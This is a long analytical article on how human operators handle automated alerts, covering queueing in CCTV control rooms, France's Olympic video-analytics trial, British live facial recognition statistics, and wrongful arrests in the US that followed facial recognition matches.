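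Several simple measures should make this easier. Schreibers and colleagues report that people work faster and more accurately when screens are labelled with place names instead of numbers. Operators who can select cameras on a map don't need to remember numbers, and an arrow can show which way each camera points. The draft standard also recommends keeping every feed in a fixed place and putting feeds from neighbouring cameras side by side, so that someone who leaves one picture on the right enters the next on the left. This arrangement plausibly helps, but Schreibers and colleagues cite a source that found no statistical evidence that it does.

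Automatic cycling, in which a screen switches from one camera to the next every few seconds or minutes, lets each screen show more feeds. But every change of picture is a sudden movement at the edge of the operator's vision, so real movement elsewhere stands out less. After each change, the operator also has to work out which place the screen is showing. Cycling suits routine checks of many cameras, for example to see whether motorway traffic is flowing normally, better than searches for brief incidents.

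Control rooms can also leave screens blank until an alarm switches them on. This draws attention to the right picture, and both the draft standard and earlier field research favour it for some tasks. In other research, however, operators found blank screens next to their main monitor distracting and uncomfortable. Placing these screens further to the side may avoid this problem and still draw attention, since a screen that suddenly lights up is easy to notice there.

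Operators' preferences are an imperfect guide to what helps them. In one experiment that Schreibers and colleagues cite, operators had an extra monitor for spotting new incidents while they dealt with one on a nearby screen. They found the extra monitor comfortable, but it didn't improve their performance.

An automated alert such as "person on ground, camera 43" shows the operator where to look, but the operator still has to decide whether the person has fallen, sat down to rest or been sleeping there all night. A single live picture may not be enough to tell. If the alert also opened a recording of the previous half minute and the views from neighbouring cameras, the operator could decide sooner and on better evidence. Otherwise, the operator has to search for this context while other alerts arrive.

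### How quickly a queue of alerts builds up

The load on a control room is the share of the operators' time that alerts take up:

Load = alerts per hour × seconds per alert ÷ (3,600 × number of operators)

If one operator handles alerts that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from an alert to its resolution is the average handling time divided by (1 − load). This is a standard result for queues in which handling times vary a good deal around their average. With an average of 30 seconds per alert, it gives:

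| Alerts per hour | Load | Average time to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 90 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 10 minutes |

Between the second and third rows, alerts rise by a fifth, but the time to resolution more than doubles. The backlog from a busy minute carries over, while the operator can't use a quiet minute to get ahead on alerts that haven't arrived yet. At 120 alerts an hour, the operator has no spare time and the queue keeps growing.

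The draft standard recommends planning for a workload of 75%, with the remaining time for rest, personal care and social contact. It allows 100% for limited periods, such as emergencies. The 75% must cover radio calls, telephone calls and ordinary watching, so alerts alone should take much less. In the Louvre case, where half a minute might have changed the outcome, even an average of two minutes would have been too slow.

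Real incidents delay the handling of other cases by more than their share of the workload suggests. Suppose an operator gets an average of 40 alerts an hour that take exactly 30 seconds each, and one incident an hour that takes ten minutes to follow. The load is 50%. The average wait before the operator starts on a new case is 110 seconds, calculated as the arrival rate times the average squared handling time, divided by 2 × (1 − load). If the same load consisted of 60 thirty-second alerts an hour, the average wait would be 15 seconds. An operator is therefore most likely to be late for a second incident while dealing properly with the first.

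When a second operator shares 108 alerts an hour with the first, the load falls to 45% and the average time to resolution drops from five minutes to about 38 seconds. If the number of alerts also doubles, the load stays at 90%, but sharing one queue still helps. Two operators who each take the next alert from a common queue resolve alerts in about 2 minutes 40 seconds on average, compared with five minutes if they have separate queues. They can share a queue only if both know all the cameras, which is harder in a room that covers five towns.

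An operator working alone may instead be tempted to spend 20 seconds on each of the 108 alerts rather than 30, which cuts the load to 60% and the average time to resolution to 50 seconds. Saving ten seconds on each check shortens the delay by more than four minutes, so a manager who measures response times will see a large improvement. But the operator has a third less time to look at the context, and may dismiss a real incident or send officers to someone who has done nothing wrong. The X-ray screeners who sped up late in busy sessions also missed more threats.

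Fewer false alerts would shorten the queue without requiring operators to work faster. Removing 18 of the 108 alerts an hour reduces the average time from five minutes to two. A higher threshold could achieve this but would cause more misses. The draft standard warns that automated detection may not reduce operators' workload if the system is unreliable or makes too many errors of either kind.

### Automated video alerts around the Paris Olympics

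France tested such software in a large public trial. A law of May 2023 allowed the authorities to use it to analyse camera footage around sporting, recreational and cultural events, including the 2024 Olympics in Paris. The software could look for eight kinds of event: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, people on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding, vehicles going the wrong way and people entering closed areas. The law prohibited facial recognition in the trial. Users included the Paris police and the transport operators SNCF and RATP.

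An official committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior French jurist, evaluated the trial and reported in early 2025 that the results varied with the task, the place and the position of the cameras. The software did comparatively well at detecting people in closed areas and vehicles going the wrong way. It did less well at judging crowd density and had trouble with abandoned objects.

These differences make sense, since any person in a closed tunnel is an incident, whereas a suitcase on a platform is one only if its owner has left it. The owner may be standing two metres away or buying coffee, and the software has to link the suitcase to them in a crowd where people constantly block the camera's view. Hodgetts and colleagues describe the same difficulty in software that follows people from one camera to another. That software also struggles when several people wear similar colours, while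 a human operator may recognise a man who has taken off a black sweatshirt and is now in a white T-shirt.

At SNCF, the software gave 270 alerts for abandoned objects. The committee classed 62% of them as false and only 21, or about one in 13, as relevant. The other 80 or so were neither, presumably because there was an object but no reason to act. An operator still has to clear these alerts, even though the software made no technical mistake.

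Checking all 270 alerts at 30 seconds each would take 2 hours and 15 minutes, or about six and a half minutes for each relevant alert. That is little work if the alerts arrived over several weeks. The greater risk is probably the cry-wolf effect, because 12 out of 13 alerts are irrelevant. Checking would also take longer if someone had to walk to the platform and inspect a bag for each alert.

The 270 alerts don't include any abandoned bags that the software failed to detect. Without a test that uses planted bags, a transport operator can work out how much staff time the software takes up, but not how far staff can rely on it when it gives no alert.

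The trial's legal basis expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had voted to extend it to 2027 through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little connection with the original bill. The government then used its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics to propose a new trial that would run until the end of 2027.

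## Live facial recognition: alerts checked quickly, misses never seen

The French trial excluded facial recognition, but several British police forces use it on the street. Each alert gives officers a photograph of a particular person to compare, which is more than a camera operator usually has, but they have only seconds to compare it. Wanted people whom the software fails to recognise walk past without triggering an alert.

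### From the camera to the street

Police usually park a van with cameras in a busy place. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes the Metropolitan Police (the Met) instead mounting cameras on lampposts and monitoring them remotely.

The software can recognise faces only in the zone of recognition, the part of the camera's view where they are sharp and detailed enough. It turns each face into a template, a digital representation of its features, and compares this with the templates of everyone on the watchlist. After an alert, the operator's screen shows the new image next to the watchlist photograph. Officers on the street may receive both images on a handheld device.

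Adjudication means deciding whether the pictures show the same person. Under the College of Policing's definitions, an engagement officer on the street does this with help from the operator. Both should allow for dim light, rain, headwear or a lowered head. If the officer finds the match credible, they stop the person and ask for proof of identity. Otherwise the person walks on, probably unaware of the alert.

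The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, studied the system that the Met and South Wales Police use and noted that the software has to return a result within seconds of filming someone. How long officers then have to check an alert depends on how far beyond the camera they stand. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person reaches an officer 10 metres beyond the camera in about 7 seconds and one 40 metres beyond it in about 29. Officers who stand further away have more time to think but are more likely to lose the person in the crowd. People are also poor at matching photographs of strangers, even without a time limit.

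### Twenty-two stops in London

In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), Fussey and Murray of the University of Essex recorded what officers did with each alert. They observed the last six of the Met's ten trial deployments, between June 2018 and February 2019, partly from inside the control room. The software has improved since then, so the study is now mainly useful for what it shows about the officers.

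The system gave 46 alerts, of which 42 were eligible for analysis. Officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that officers had stopped the wrong person in 14 of the 22 cases.

Officers often had to decide under poor conditions. In Soho, the camera caught only the face of a blond man in his twenties, so the control room couldn't tell the street team what he was wearing. The team looked for him in Leicester Square just before Christmas but never found him. On another occasion, when radios and tablets failed, an officer decided very quickly, ran out of the van and stopped the wrong man. A later comparison of the two pictures showed important differences.

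The workload was also uneven. One deployment produced a single alert in ten hours, and officers accepted it even though it was wrong. At another, in Romford, three alerts arrived within four minutes, and the control room couldn't deal with the second because it was still busy with the first.

### Did the officers defer to the software?

Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene". When officers in the van disagreed about a match, intervening became the practice. Officers accepted all of the first seven eligible alerts, and six of those were wrong. Officers were told in briefings never to treat an alert as proof, but at one briefing an officer described the system as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

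The results support this finding. Officers were supposed to decide on the balance of probability, accepting a match only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. If they had judged well, more than half of their stops should have been of the right person, but only 8 of 22 were. The sample is small, but it suggests that officers accepted the system's matches too readily.

However, officers rejected 16 (46%) of the 35 alerts that followed the first seven. Some were easy to reject because the two pictures showed people of different sexes or ethnicities. Rejecting alerts also made the stops more accurate. At least 19% of the eligible alerts were correct, compared with 36% of the stops.

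Handheld devices were meant to provide a second check on matches, but they only led to more stops. Street officers never used them to reject a match that the control room had accepted. At the last deployment, street officers made the deciding call to stop someone five times, mostly while the control room was still deliberating. Two of the five people were wanted. One of the other three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged the alert not credible.

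A second check can make wrongful stops more common if either officer can order one. Suppose two officers work independently, and each rejects 60% of false alerts and accepts 90% of true ones:

| Who can order a stop | False alerts rejected | True alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 60% | 90% |
| Either of two officers | 36% | 99% |
| Two officers who must agree | 84% | 81% |

Romford resembled the second row. EU law requires something closer to the third for some uses of facial recognition.

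Nobody knows how many of the 16 rejections were right, because police don't check the identity of people they let walk on. Two cases suggest that some may have been wrong. In Soho, officers in the van were starting to conclude that a man looked the wrong age for the watchlist photograph, but a colleague had already run out and stopped him, and he was wanted. At Romford, the control room rejected an alert, but street officers stopped the person anyway, who turned out to be wanted.

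Without those impulsive colleagues, both wanted people would have gone free, and police statistics would have counted the alerts as software errors. The College of Policing defines a false alert as one where the operator decides that the pictures don't match, even if nobody stops the person. An operator who wrongly rejects a true alert therefore creates a miss that the police record as a false alert.

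A correct match could also flag someone who was no longer wanted. Officers at Romford stopped a man on the watchlist whose case the courts had already dealt with. His photograph stayed on the list, and he triggered another alert 78 minutes later.

### Fewer false alerts

Fussey and Murray give similarity scores for the last four deployments, where the threshold was 0.55. All nine wrongful stops in those deployments came from scores of 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct stops came from scores of 0.61 or more. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrongful stops but missed two wanted people.

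The Met's false alerts have since fallen from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the SE Londoner. Better software and a higher threshold probably each explain part of the change. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports 12 false alerts in 2025 from more than 3 million faces. That is about one in 250,000, whereas College of Policing guidance accepts up to one in 1,000. At the Met's rate, the railway station with 100,000 passers-by a day would have one false alert every two or three days, instead of the hundred a day that the guidance would allow.

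Officers don't seem to have become much better at recognising the false alerts that remain. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that between September 2024 and September 2025 the Met made 962 arrests after deployments and falsely flagged ten people. Officers spoke briefly to six of them and did not stop the other four. In the earlier trials, officers cleared 16 of 30 false alerts, if all 16 rejections were correct. Ten cases are too few for a firm comparison, but wrongful stops have fallen mainly because the system produces fewer false alerts.

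Eight of the ten people were black. Whether chance could explain this depends on who walked past the cameras. Eight or more out of ten would be black by chance about 5% of the time if half the passers-by were black, and about 0.3% of the time if a third were.

Essex Police use different software, made by the company Corsight. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, gives the force's totals before it paused deployments in August 2025, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives those since it resumed in April 2026:

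| Essex Police | Before the pause | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 76 | 22 |
| Faces compared | 2,586,230 | about 353,000 |
| Alerts | 350 | 173 |
| False alerts | 4 | 0 |
| Interventions | not given | 143 |
| Arrests | 120 | 57 |

The newer figures come from a Corsight announcement. Officers did not intervene after 30 of the 173 alerts, perhaps because they lost some of the people in the crowd. Without an identity check, the claim that those 30 alerts were correct can rest only on a comparison of pictures. Of the 143 interventions, 86 did not lead to an arrest, but officers may still have stopped the right people, because Essex watchlists can also include missing people and people under court orders who may be doing nothing wrong.

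### A passport that did not end the stop

In 2024 the Met's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with an anti-knife-crime group. Officers held him for almost half an hour, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents, according to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*. Thompson says in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment* that his bank cards and passport "weren't enough to convince the police".

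A passport should normally be enough to clear a false match. A wanted man could carry someone else's, but the officers in this case seem to have given more weight to a similarity score than to a passport. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue, according to Computer Weekly, that an alert alone doesn't give police reasonable suspicion, so the person has no legal duty to answer questions. Someone facing several officers may not know this or may not want to refuse.

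Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court, which dismissed their case in April 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* reports that the court found adequate constraints on where the Met could use the technology and whom it could look for. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police because their policy left officers too much discretion.

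The Met case was about these rules, so the judgment doesn't decide how carefully officers have to check an alert or how soon they must accept evidence that it is wrong. Thompson said he would appeal. The Met had separately paid him to settle his damages claim, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*.

### What the alert records leave out

During a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the Met's cameras and police made 173 arrests. London's railway police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that cost £320,000. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rail trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

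The railway result could have occurred because hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras, or because many did and the system missed them. The number of alerts is not enough to tell which happened, because it depends on both how many people on the watchlist walk past and what share of them the system recognises.

The Essex figures have the same problem. Before the pause, the system gave one alert for about every 7,400 faces, and since April it has given one for about every 2,000. The software may have improved, or the police may have used longer watchlists or chosen places where more wanted people go. The two totals may also count faces differently.

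Sussex Police described their system as "100 percent" accurate after it produced 61 alerts in three months, none of them false, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That figure doesn't count misses, so it would be the same whether 61 people on the watchlist had passed the cameras or 600.

Police occasionally notice a miss by luck. The blond man whom officers lost in Leicester Square had already walked across the camera's whole field of view without triggering an alert, which the researchers knew only because he came back.

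### Did the Essex system find 89% or 51%?

Two studies used known people to measure how often the Essex system recognises someone on its watchlist. At the force's threshold of 55, one found a hit rate of 89% and the other 50.7%.

The higher figure comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory ran the software on video from five Met deployments in London in 2022, not from the Essex cameras. In those deployments, 401 actors, extras and police cadets had walked through the crowd. The lower figure comes from University of Cambridge researchers, who had 188 actors walk past working police vans in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

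Chance can't explain the gap of 38 percentage points between the two results. If each actor in Chelmsford had walked past once, the margin of error would be about 7 points.

The London test had several advantages. Its organisers told participants to walk through the zone of recognition and not to look down at their phones. They also took new photographs of everyone under even indoor lighting, and all five days were bright and sunny. The hit rate still varied from 84% to 93% between locations and days. That range is much smaller than 38 points, but a test held only in sunshine can't measure how the system performs in cloudy weather. Jennings dates the Cambridge test to between December and March.

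The London test also used recorded video, whereas a van must process every face as people walk past. Cameras in Chelmsford may have been at worse angles, and some actors may have passed outside the zone of recognition. No one has published a test that separates these causes. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises Essex Police, recommended bringing the two research teams together to find out why their results differed.

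The Cambridge figure is probably the better guide to how the force's vans performed at the time, because it came from those vans in their normal surroundings. It may not describe the current system, since Corsight says it has changed the software. If all 173 alerts since April were true, a hit rate of 89% would mean that people on the watchlist passed undetected about 21 times. At 50.7%, it would have happened about 168 times, almost as often as the system detected them.

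Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says both studies show that the algorithm performs "at a high level". That is fair for false alerts, but the absence of an alert is hardly reliable when the system misses half of the people it is meant to find.

The system may also miss some groups more often than others. The Cambridge researchers found that it was significantly more likely to recognise black participants than others. In the London video it missed 6% of black men and 14% of white men, although the differences between ethnic groups there were not statistically significant.

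### Checking strangers or planting known faces

A force could try to count its misses by checking a random sample of the people who trigger no alert. In the railway station example, 99,884 people trigger none, and four of them are wanted. If the force checked 1% of them, or 999 people, every day, it would find one missed person every 25 days on average.

The force would also learn very little from finding nobody. If a random sample of 999 people included no wanted person, the true share of wanted people could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would allow for about 300 missed people a day, so the force couldn't use the sample to tell an excellent system from a useless one.

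Even this assumes that someone can tell whether an unflagged person is wanted. An officer checking an alert compares the face with one photograph, but an unflagged face would have to be checked against the whole watchlist. At one second per photograph, a watchlist of 18,000 would take five hours. Asking people for identity documents would be quicker, but the police would have to stop 999 people a day without reason to suspect them.

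Seeding, or sending known people from a test watchlist past the cameras, avoids all these problems. If 100 seeded passages produce 80 alerts, the estimated hit rate is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 8 points, and would fall to 4 points with 400 passages.

These margins assume that the passages are independent. Ten officers who each walk past ten times provide less information than 100 people who each walk past once, because some faces may be consistently easier for the software to recognise than others. In the extreme case, where each officer gets the same result every time, the test has only ten independent results and a margin of about 25 points.

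Seeded volunteers also differ from the people police want to find, because they usually have recent photographs and no reason to hide their faces. Jennings notes that police photographs may be several years old, and that a photograph taken in childhood is more likely to fail to match once it is more than five years old. A force could make the test more realistic by using its staff's old identity photographs and running it on dark and rainy days as well.

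According to the Data Ethics Committee's notes, poor watchlist photographs were the main cause of false alerts in Essex, and the system now rejects them. This is sensible, but the system can't find a person whose photograph it has rejected unless police obtain a better one, and a test with good photographs won't count that as a miss.

The official hit rate also measures only whether the system raises an alert, so it excludes true alerts that an officer rejects and people whom the street team loses. Seeding could measure these failures too if the officers didn't know who the volunteers were. It would then work much like threat image projection at airports, although officers would sometimes spend time stopping a colleague.

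### More hits at what price?

The College of Policing's warning about chasing a high hit rate applied to Essex Police when they considered lowering their threshold from 55 to 51. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, told them that the laboratory's analysis showed a gain of 1.7% in identifications and an increase of 0.23% in false alarms, and that the lower threshold was not necessarily worth it.

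If both figures are percentage points, the system at the railway station would find one more wanted person about every three days and produce about 230 more false alerts every day, or nearly 700 for each extra person found. The added false alerts alone would exceed the College's limit of 0.1%. Taylor also advised against a threshold above 55, because the system might then miss dangerous offenders.

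A shorter watchlist reduces false alerts without lowering the hit rate for the people who remain on it. The software compares each passer-by with every photograph, and each comparison has a small chance of producing a false match. The laboratory estimated a false-alert rate of one in 5,700 with 18,000 photographs and one in 57,000 with 1,800. The station would have about 18 false alerts a day with the longer list and two with the shorter one. (These rates are rough, because the laboratory scaled them down from a test with 180,000 photographs in which only three people triggered false alerts.)

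The College's warning is sound, but a force that reports only its false alerts can make the opposite mistake and set the threshold too high. The Met's rate of one false alert in 250,000 faces is impressive, but the public can't judge whether the threshold is right unless the Met also publishes a recent hit rate from seeded tests.

The Essex results also suggest that lowering the threshold may not raise the hit rate much. In the laboratory's analysis, lowering it by four points added 1.7 percentage points to the hit rate, while the hit rates in two tests at the same threshold differed by 38 percentage points. The gain might be larger in poor light, where more true matches probably score just below the threshold. Even so, a force that wants to miss fewer people should first try better camera positions, lighting and photographs, and repeat the seeded test after each change.

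## Facial recognition searches that led to wrongful arrests

A detective's facial recognition search compares one picture of an unknown suspect, often a frame from a security camera, with a stored gallery of driving licence or custody photographs. Unlike the operator of a live system, which scans a crowd for people on a wanted list, the detective does not have to decide before someone walks away, so there is time to look for other evidence before making an arrest. Even so, Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* cites Clare Garvie of the Policing Project as saying that at least 16 wrongful arrests are known to have followed false matches.

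### A full list, even without the culprit

The software compares the detective's picture, called the probe, with every photograph in the gallery and ranks the photographs by similarity. NIST (2019), the US institute that tests such software, distinguishes "identification" searches, which have a similarity threshold above zero, from "investigation" searches, which have a threshold of zero and so return the most similar faces in the gallery, however weak the resemblance. If the gallery has no photograph of the culprit, an investigation search still gives the detective a full list of other people.

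A good reason to search without a threshold is that a threshold would hide some correct matches. NIST found that for at least 5% of images, the software often ranks the right person first but with a score too weak to tell a true match from a false one. A threshold also wouldn't remove every lookalike from a large gallery. Police searched 49 million photographs in the case of Robert Williams, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026). If one in a million comparisons between different people passes the threshold, a search of that size would still return about 49 false matches.

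The operator therefore has to conclude alone that none of the faces match. As with clearing a bag, this is harder than choosing a match because the operator has to reject every face on the list.

### Matching the faces of strangers

People recognise their friends even in bad photographs, but they are much worse at matching strangers. *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that passport officers comparing photographs with the people presenting them accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" ones. In a second test the officers did no better than students, and longer experience didn't help.

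Choosing from a list is harder still. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested viewers on lists of eight faces that software had picked from more than a million Australian passport photographs. Half of the lists contained an older photograph of the person being searched for. Viewers had 18 seconds to pick a face or say the person wasn't there. Untrained people and passport staff who checked such lists in their daily work both judged 48% of the lists correctly, while specialist facial examiners judged 69% correctly.

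The examiners missed the right person as often as everyone else, but they picked the wrong person less often. Avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill for a detective, because a wrong pick puts an innocent person under suspicion, while a miss leaves a case unsolved. It is unclear whether training produced this skill, since only seven examiners took part and people with a natural talent for faces may have been more likely to stay in the job.

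The reliability of an operator's pick also depends on how often the culprit is on the list. Suppose an operator picks the culprit from 60% of the lists that include him, an innocent person from another 15% of those lists, and an innocent person from 40% of the lists that don't include him. These rates are invented, and they put the operator between the passport staff and the examiners. If the culprit is on 50 of 100 lists, the operator makes about 30 right picks and 28 wrong ones. If he is on only 20, the operator makes 12 right picks and 35 wrong ones. The detective can't tell which situation applies, because a list looks much the same with or without the culprit.

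### What the display adds

The order of search results seems to influence people even when it is random. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Detectives may well treat the top face in a facial recognition search the same way, although the experiment used only fingerprints.

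Seeing a verdict also shifts people's answers. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) analysed how 343 volunteers judged 12 pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another person. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels contained no useful information.

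| Label on the pair | Strangers judged to be the same person | True matches recognised | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |

The differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error, but the criterion was clearly lower with the label "same person" than with "different people". The volunteers apparently told faces apart equally well in both cases but needed less resemblance to answer "same". Labels from computers and from people had the same effect, although 18% of volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications and only 8% said they distrusted computers'. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* summarises an earlier experiment in which people followed such labels even after the researchers had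 told them to ignore the labels.

Showing a similarity score instead of a verdict may not help much. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found that people were equally accurate with either, and warn that the system's output can bias its users. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 participants lists of three candidates, none of whom was the culprit, with scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the probe, but they chose all three faces about equally often. More worryingly, 74% of participants wrongly chose one of the three.

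Information about a candidate's past affected participants' choices more than scores did. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned descriptions to the candidates, so that one had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one was a former member of the coast guard. 57% of participants chose somebody, and about half of those chose the man with the convictions. Another 22 people chose the man in prison, who couldn't have committed the crime. Many participants probably hadn't read the descriptions closely, since only 14% passed the attention check. The faces in the two tasks also differed in race, so the comparison between scores and personal histories is uncertain.

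Longer candidate lists are more likely to include the culprit, but they also contain more lookalikes. Argueta and colleagues describe a study in which professional face examiners judged lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners identified the right person less often and chose the wrong person more often. If each innocent face had a 1% chance of looking like a convincing match, a list of 10 would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such face, and a list of 243, the number in the Williams search, would have a 91% chance. The 91% figure is too high for a real list, because faces further down resemble the probe image less.

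Better software can also make the operator's job harder. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of strangers whom commercial software could mistake for the same person. The reviewers made the same mistake with 8.5% of the pairs that would pass only a lenient matching threshold and 21% of those that would pass a strict one.

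Strict thresholds still leave far fewer false matches overall than lenient ones, although reviewers are more than twice as likely to accept each false match that remains. Among a million comparisons between different people, about 900 would fall in the lenient range that Edakoth and colleagues used and about nine in the strict range. At the measured error rates, reviewers would accept about 77 of the 900 and two of the nine. The choice of software also matters, because reviewers' error rates varied nearly twofold among four programs of similar accuracy.

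All these experiments used clearer pictures than many detectives have. Police often search with low-resolution images of partly hidden faces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues found that people rely more on the software's decision when a mask covers part of the face. A blurred image probably has a similar effect. If so, operators rely more on the software when poor images make it less reliable.

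Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and personal details, shuffling the candidates, and having a second person repeat the comparison without knowing the first person's answer. They also suggest adding faces of people who can't be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime. Picking one is certainly a mistake, so police could measure how often operators pick the wrong person, much as airports use test images to measure misses.

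### Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The following March, the Michigan State Police ran a poor-quality frame from the shop's security video through their facial recognition system. It returned 243 candidates ranked by similarity to the thief, and the examiner chose the ninth, an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams.

Detroit police then put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had seen the theft only on video. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams at his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the picture of the thief next to his own face to show that they were different men. Prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks later.

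Ten months passed between the match and the arrest, so haste doesn't explain the mistake. In that time a detective could have visited Williams and compared him with the picture, or asked where he had been that evening. Williams had posted a video from his car at around the time of the theft. The examiner could have reported that the image was too poor to use, and whoever approved the warrant could have asked what the contractor had witnessed.

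### When a witness confirms the match

The contractor's choice came from the same video as the first piece of evidence, although it looked like a second piece. Even a witness who saw the crime can't provide fully independent confirmation. The software selects a photograph because it resembles the culprit, so the photograph will probably also resemble the witness's memory of the culprit. The witness and the software can therefore both mistake an innocent lookalike for the culprit.

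Argueta and colleagues measured this effect with 104 students. Each student studied photographs of a man for a few minutes and later looked through a lineup of six faces. Some lineups included the man. In others, the researchers replaced him with the closest lookalike that software found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. The other five faces were fillers, representing people whom police know to be innocent.

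| Person in the suspect's place | Students who chose that person |
|---|---|
| The right man | 55% |
| Lookalike from 500 photographs | 8% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 photographs | 9% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 photographs | 20% |

In the lineups with the last kind of lookalike, about 8% of the students on average chose each filler, and more than twice as many chose the lookalike. Fillers protect an innocent suspect only if they resemble the culprit about as much as the suspect does.

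These results also give a rough estimate of how much a witness's identification adds to the evidence against a suspect. With the smallest gallery, students were 6.7 times as likely to choose the right man as to choose the lookalike (55% against 8.2%). With the largest gallery, they were only 2.7 times as likely. If a search lead has a one in four chance of being right, a witness's choice would raise this to 69% with the first ratio but only 48% with the second, which would leave the suspect slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

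The experiment used only eight men as culprits, and the students had studied their faces more carefully than most witnesses can. The gallery of 24,000 was also tiny by police standards. A search of millions of photographs should find closer lookalikes, which would make a witness's choice even weaker evidence. Officers can weaken it further with remarks that encourage the witness to agree with the software, which the Federation of American Scientists says has happened in some cases.

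### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and false identity cards to defraud banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. According to the complaint Angela Lipps later filed, police ran the photograph from one of the false cards through Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service, which matched it to Lipps. She lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

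Even a correct match would have identified only the person on the card, who wasn't necessarily the woman in the bank. Attack of the Fanboy and Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* describe other signs of a mistake listed in the complaint. Lipps has a neck tattoo, but the woman in the security footage had none. No bank witness had identified Lipps, and her travel and financial records would have shown that she was in Tennessee.

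West Fargo police saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it. A Fargo detective sought a warrant and, the complaint alleges, presented the match as a positive identification without saying that nobody had verified it. If that is true, the judge had no way of knowing that the match was unverified.

US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, and says nobody interviewed her during that time. Courts in the state where a fugitive is arrested don't normally review whether the state requesting extradition has enough evidence, so Tennessee's courts were unlikely to correct the mistake. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 December, 163 days after the arrest. According to the complaint, she had by then lost her home, her car and her belongings.

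In March 2026, Fargo officials acknowledged errors in the investigation. Lipps sued the city and the detective that September, and police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by the facial recognition vendor CaraComp.

### Documents that contradict a match

Unlike Lipps, Jason Killinger had a chance to show evidence before his arrest, but it made no difference. In September 2023 the facial recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched him to a man the casino had banned. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that he had several identity documents with him, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer phoned a sergeant, who told the officer to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints.

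The officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with somebody at the state's licensing office, which would explain the contradiction. Under that theory, even a genuine licence was further evidence of fraud, so no document could have cleared him. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

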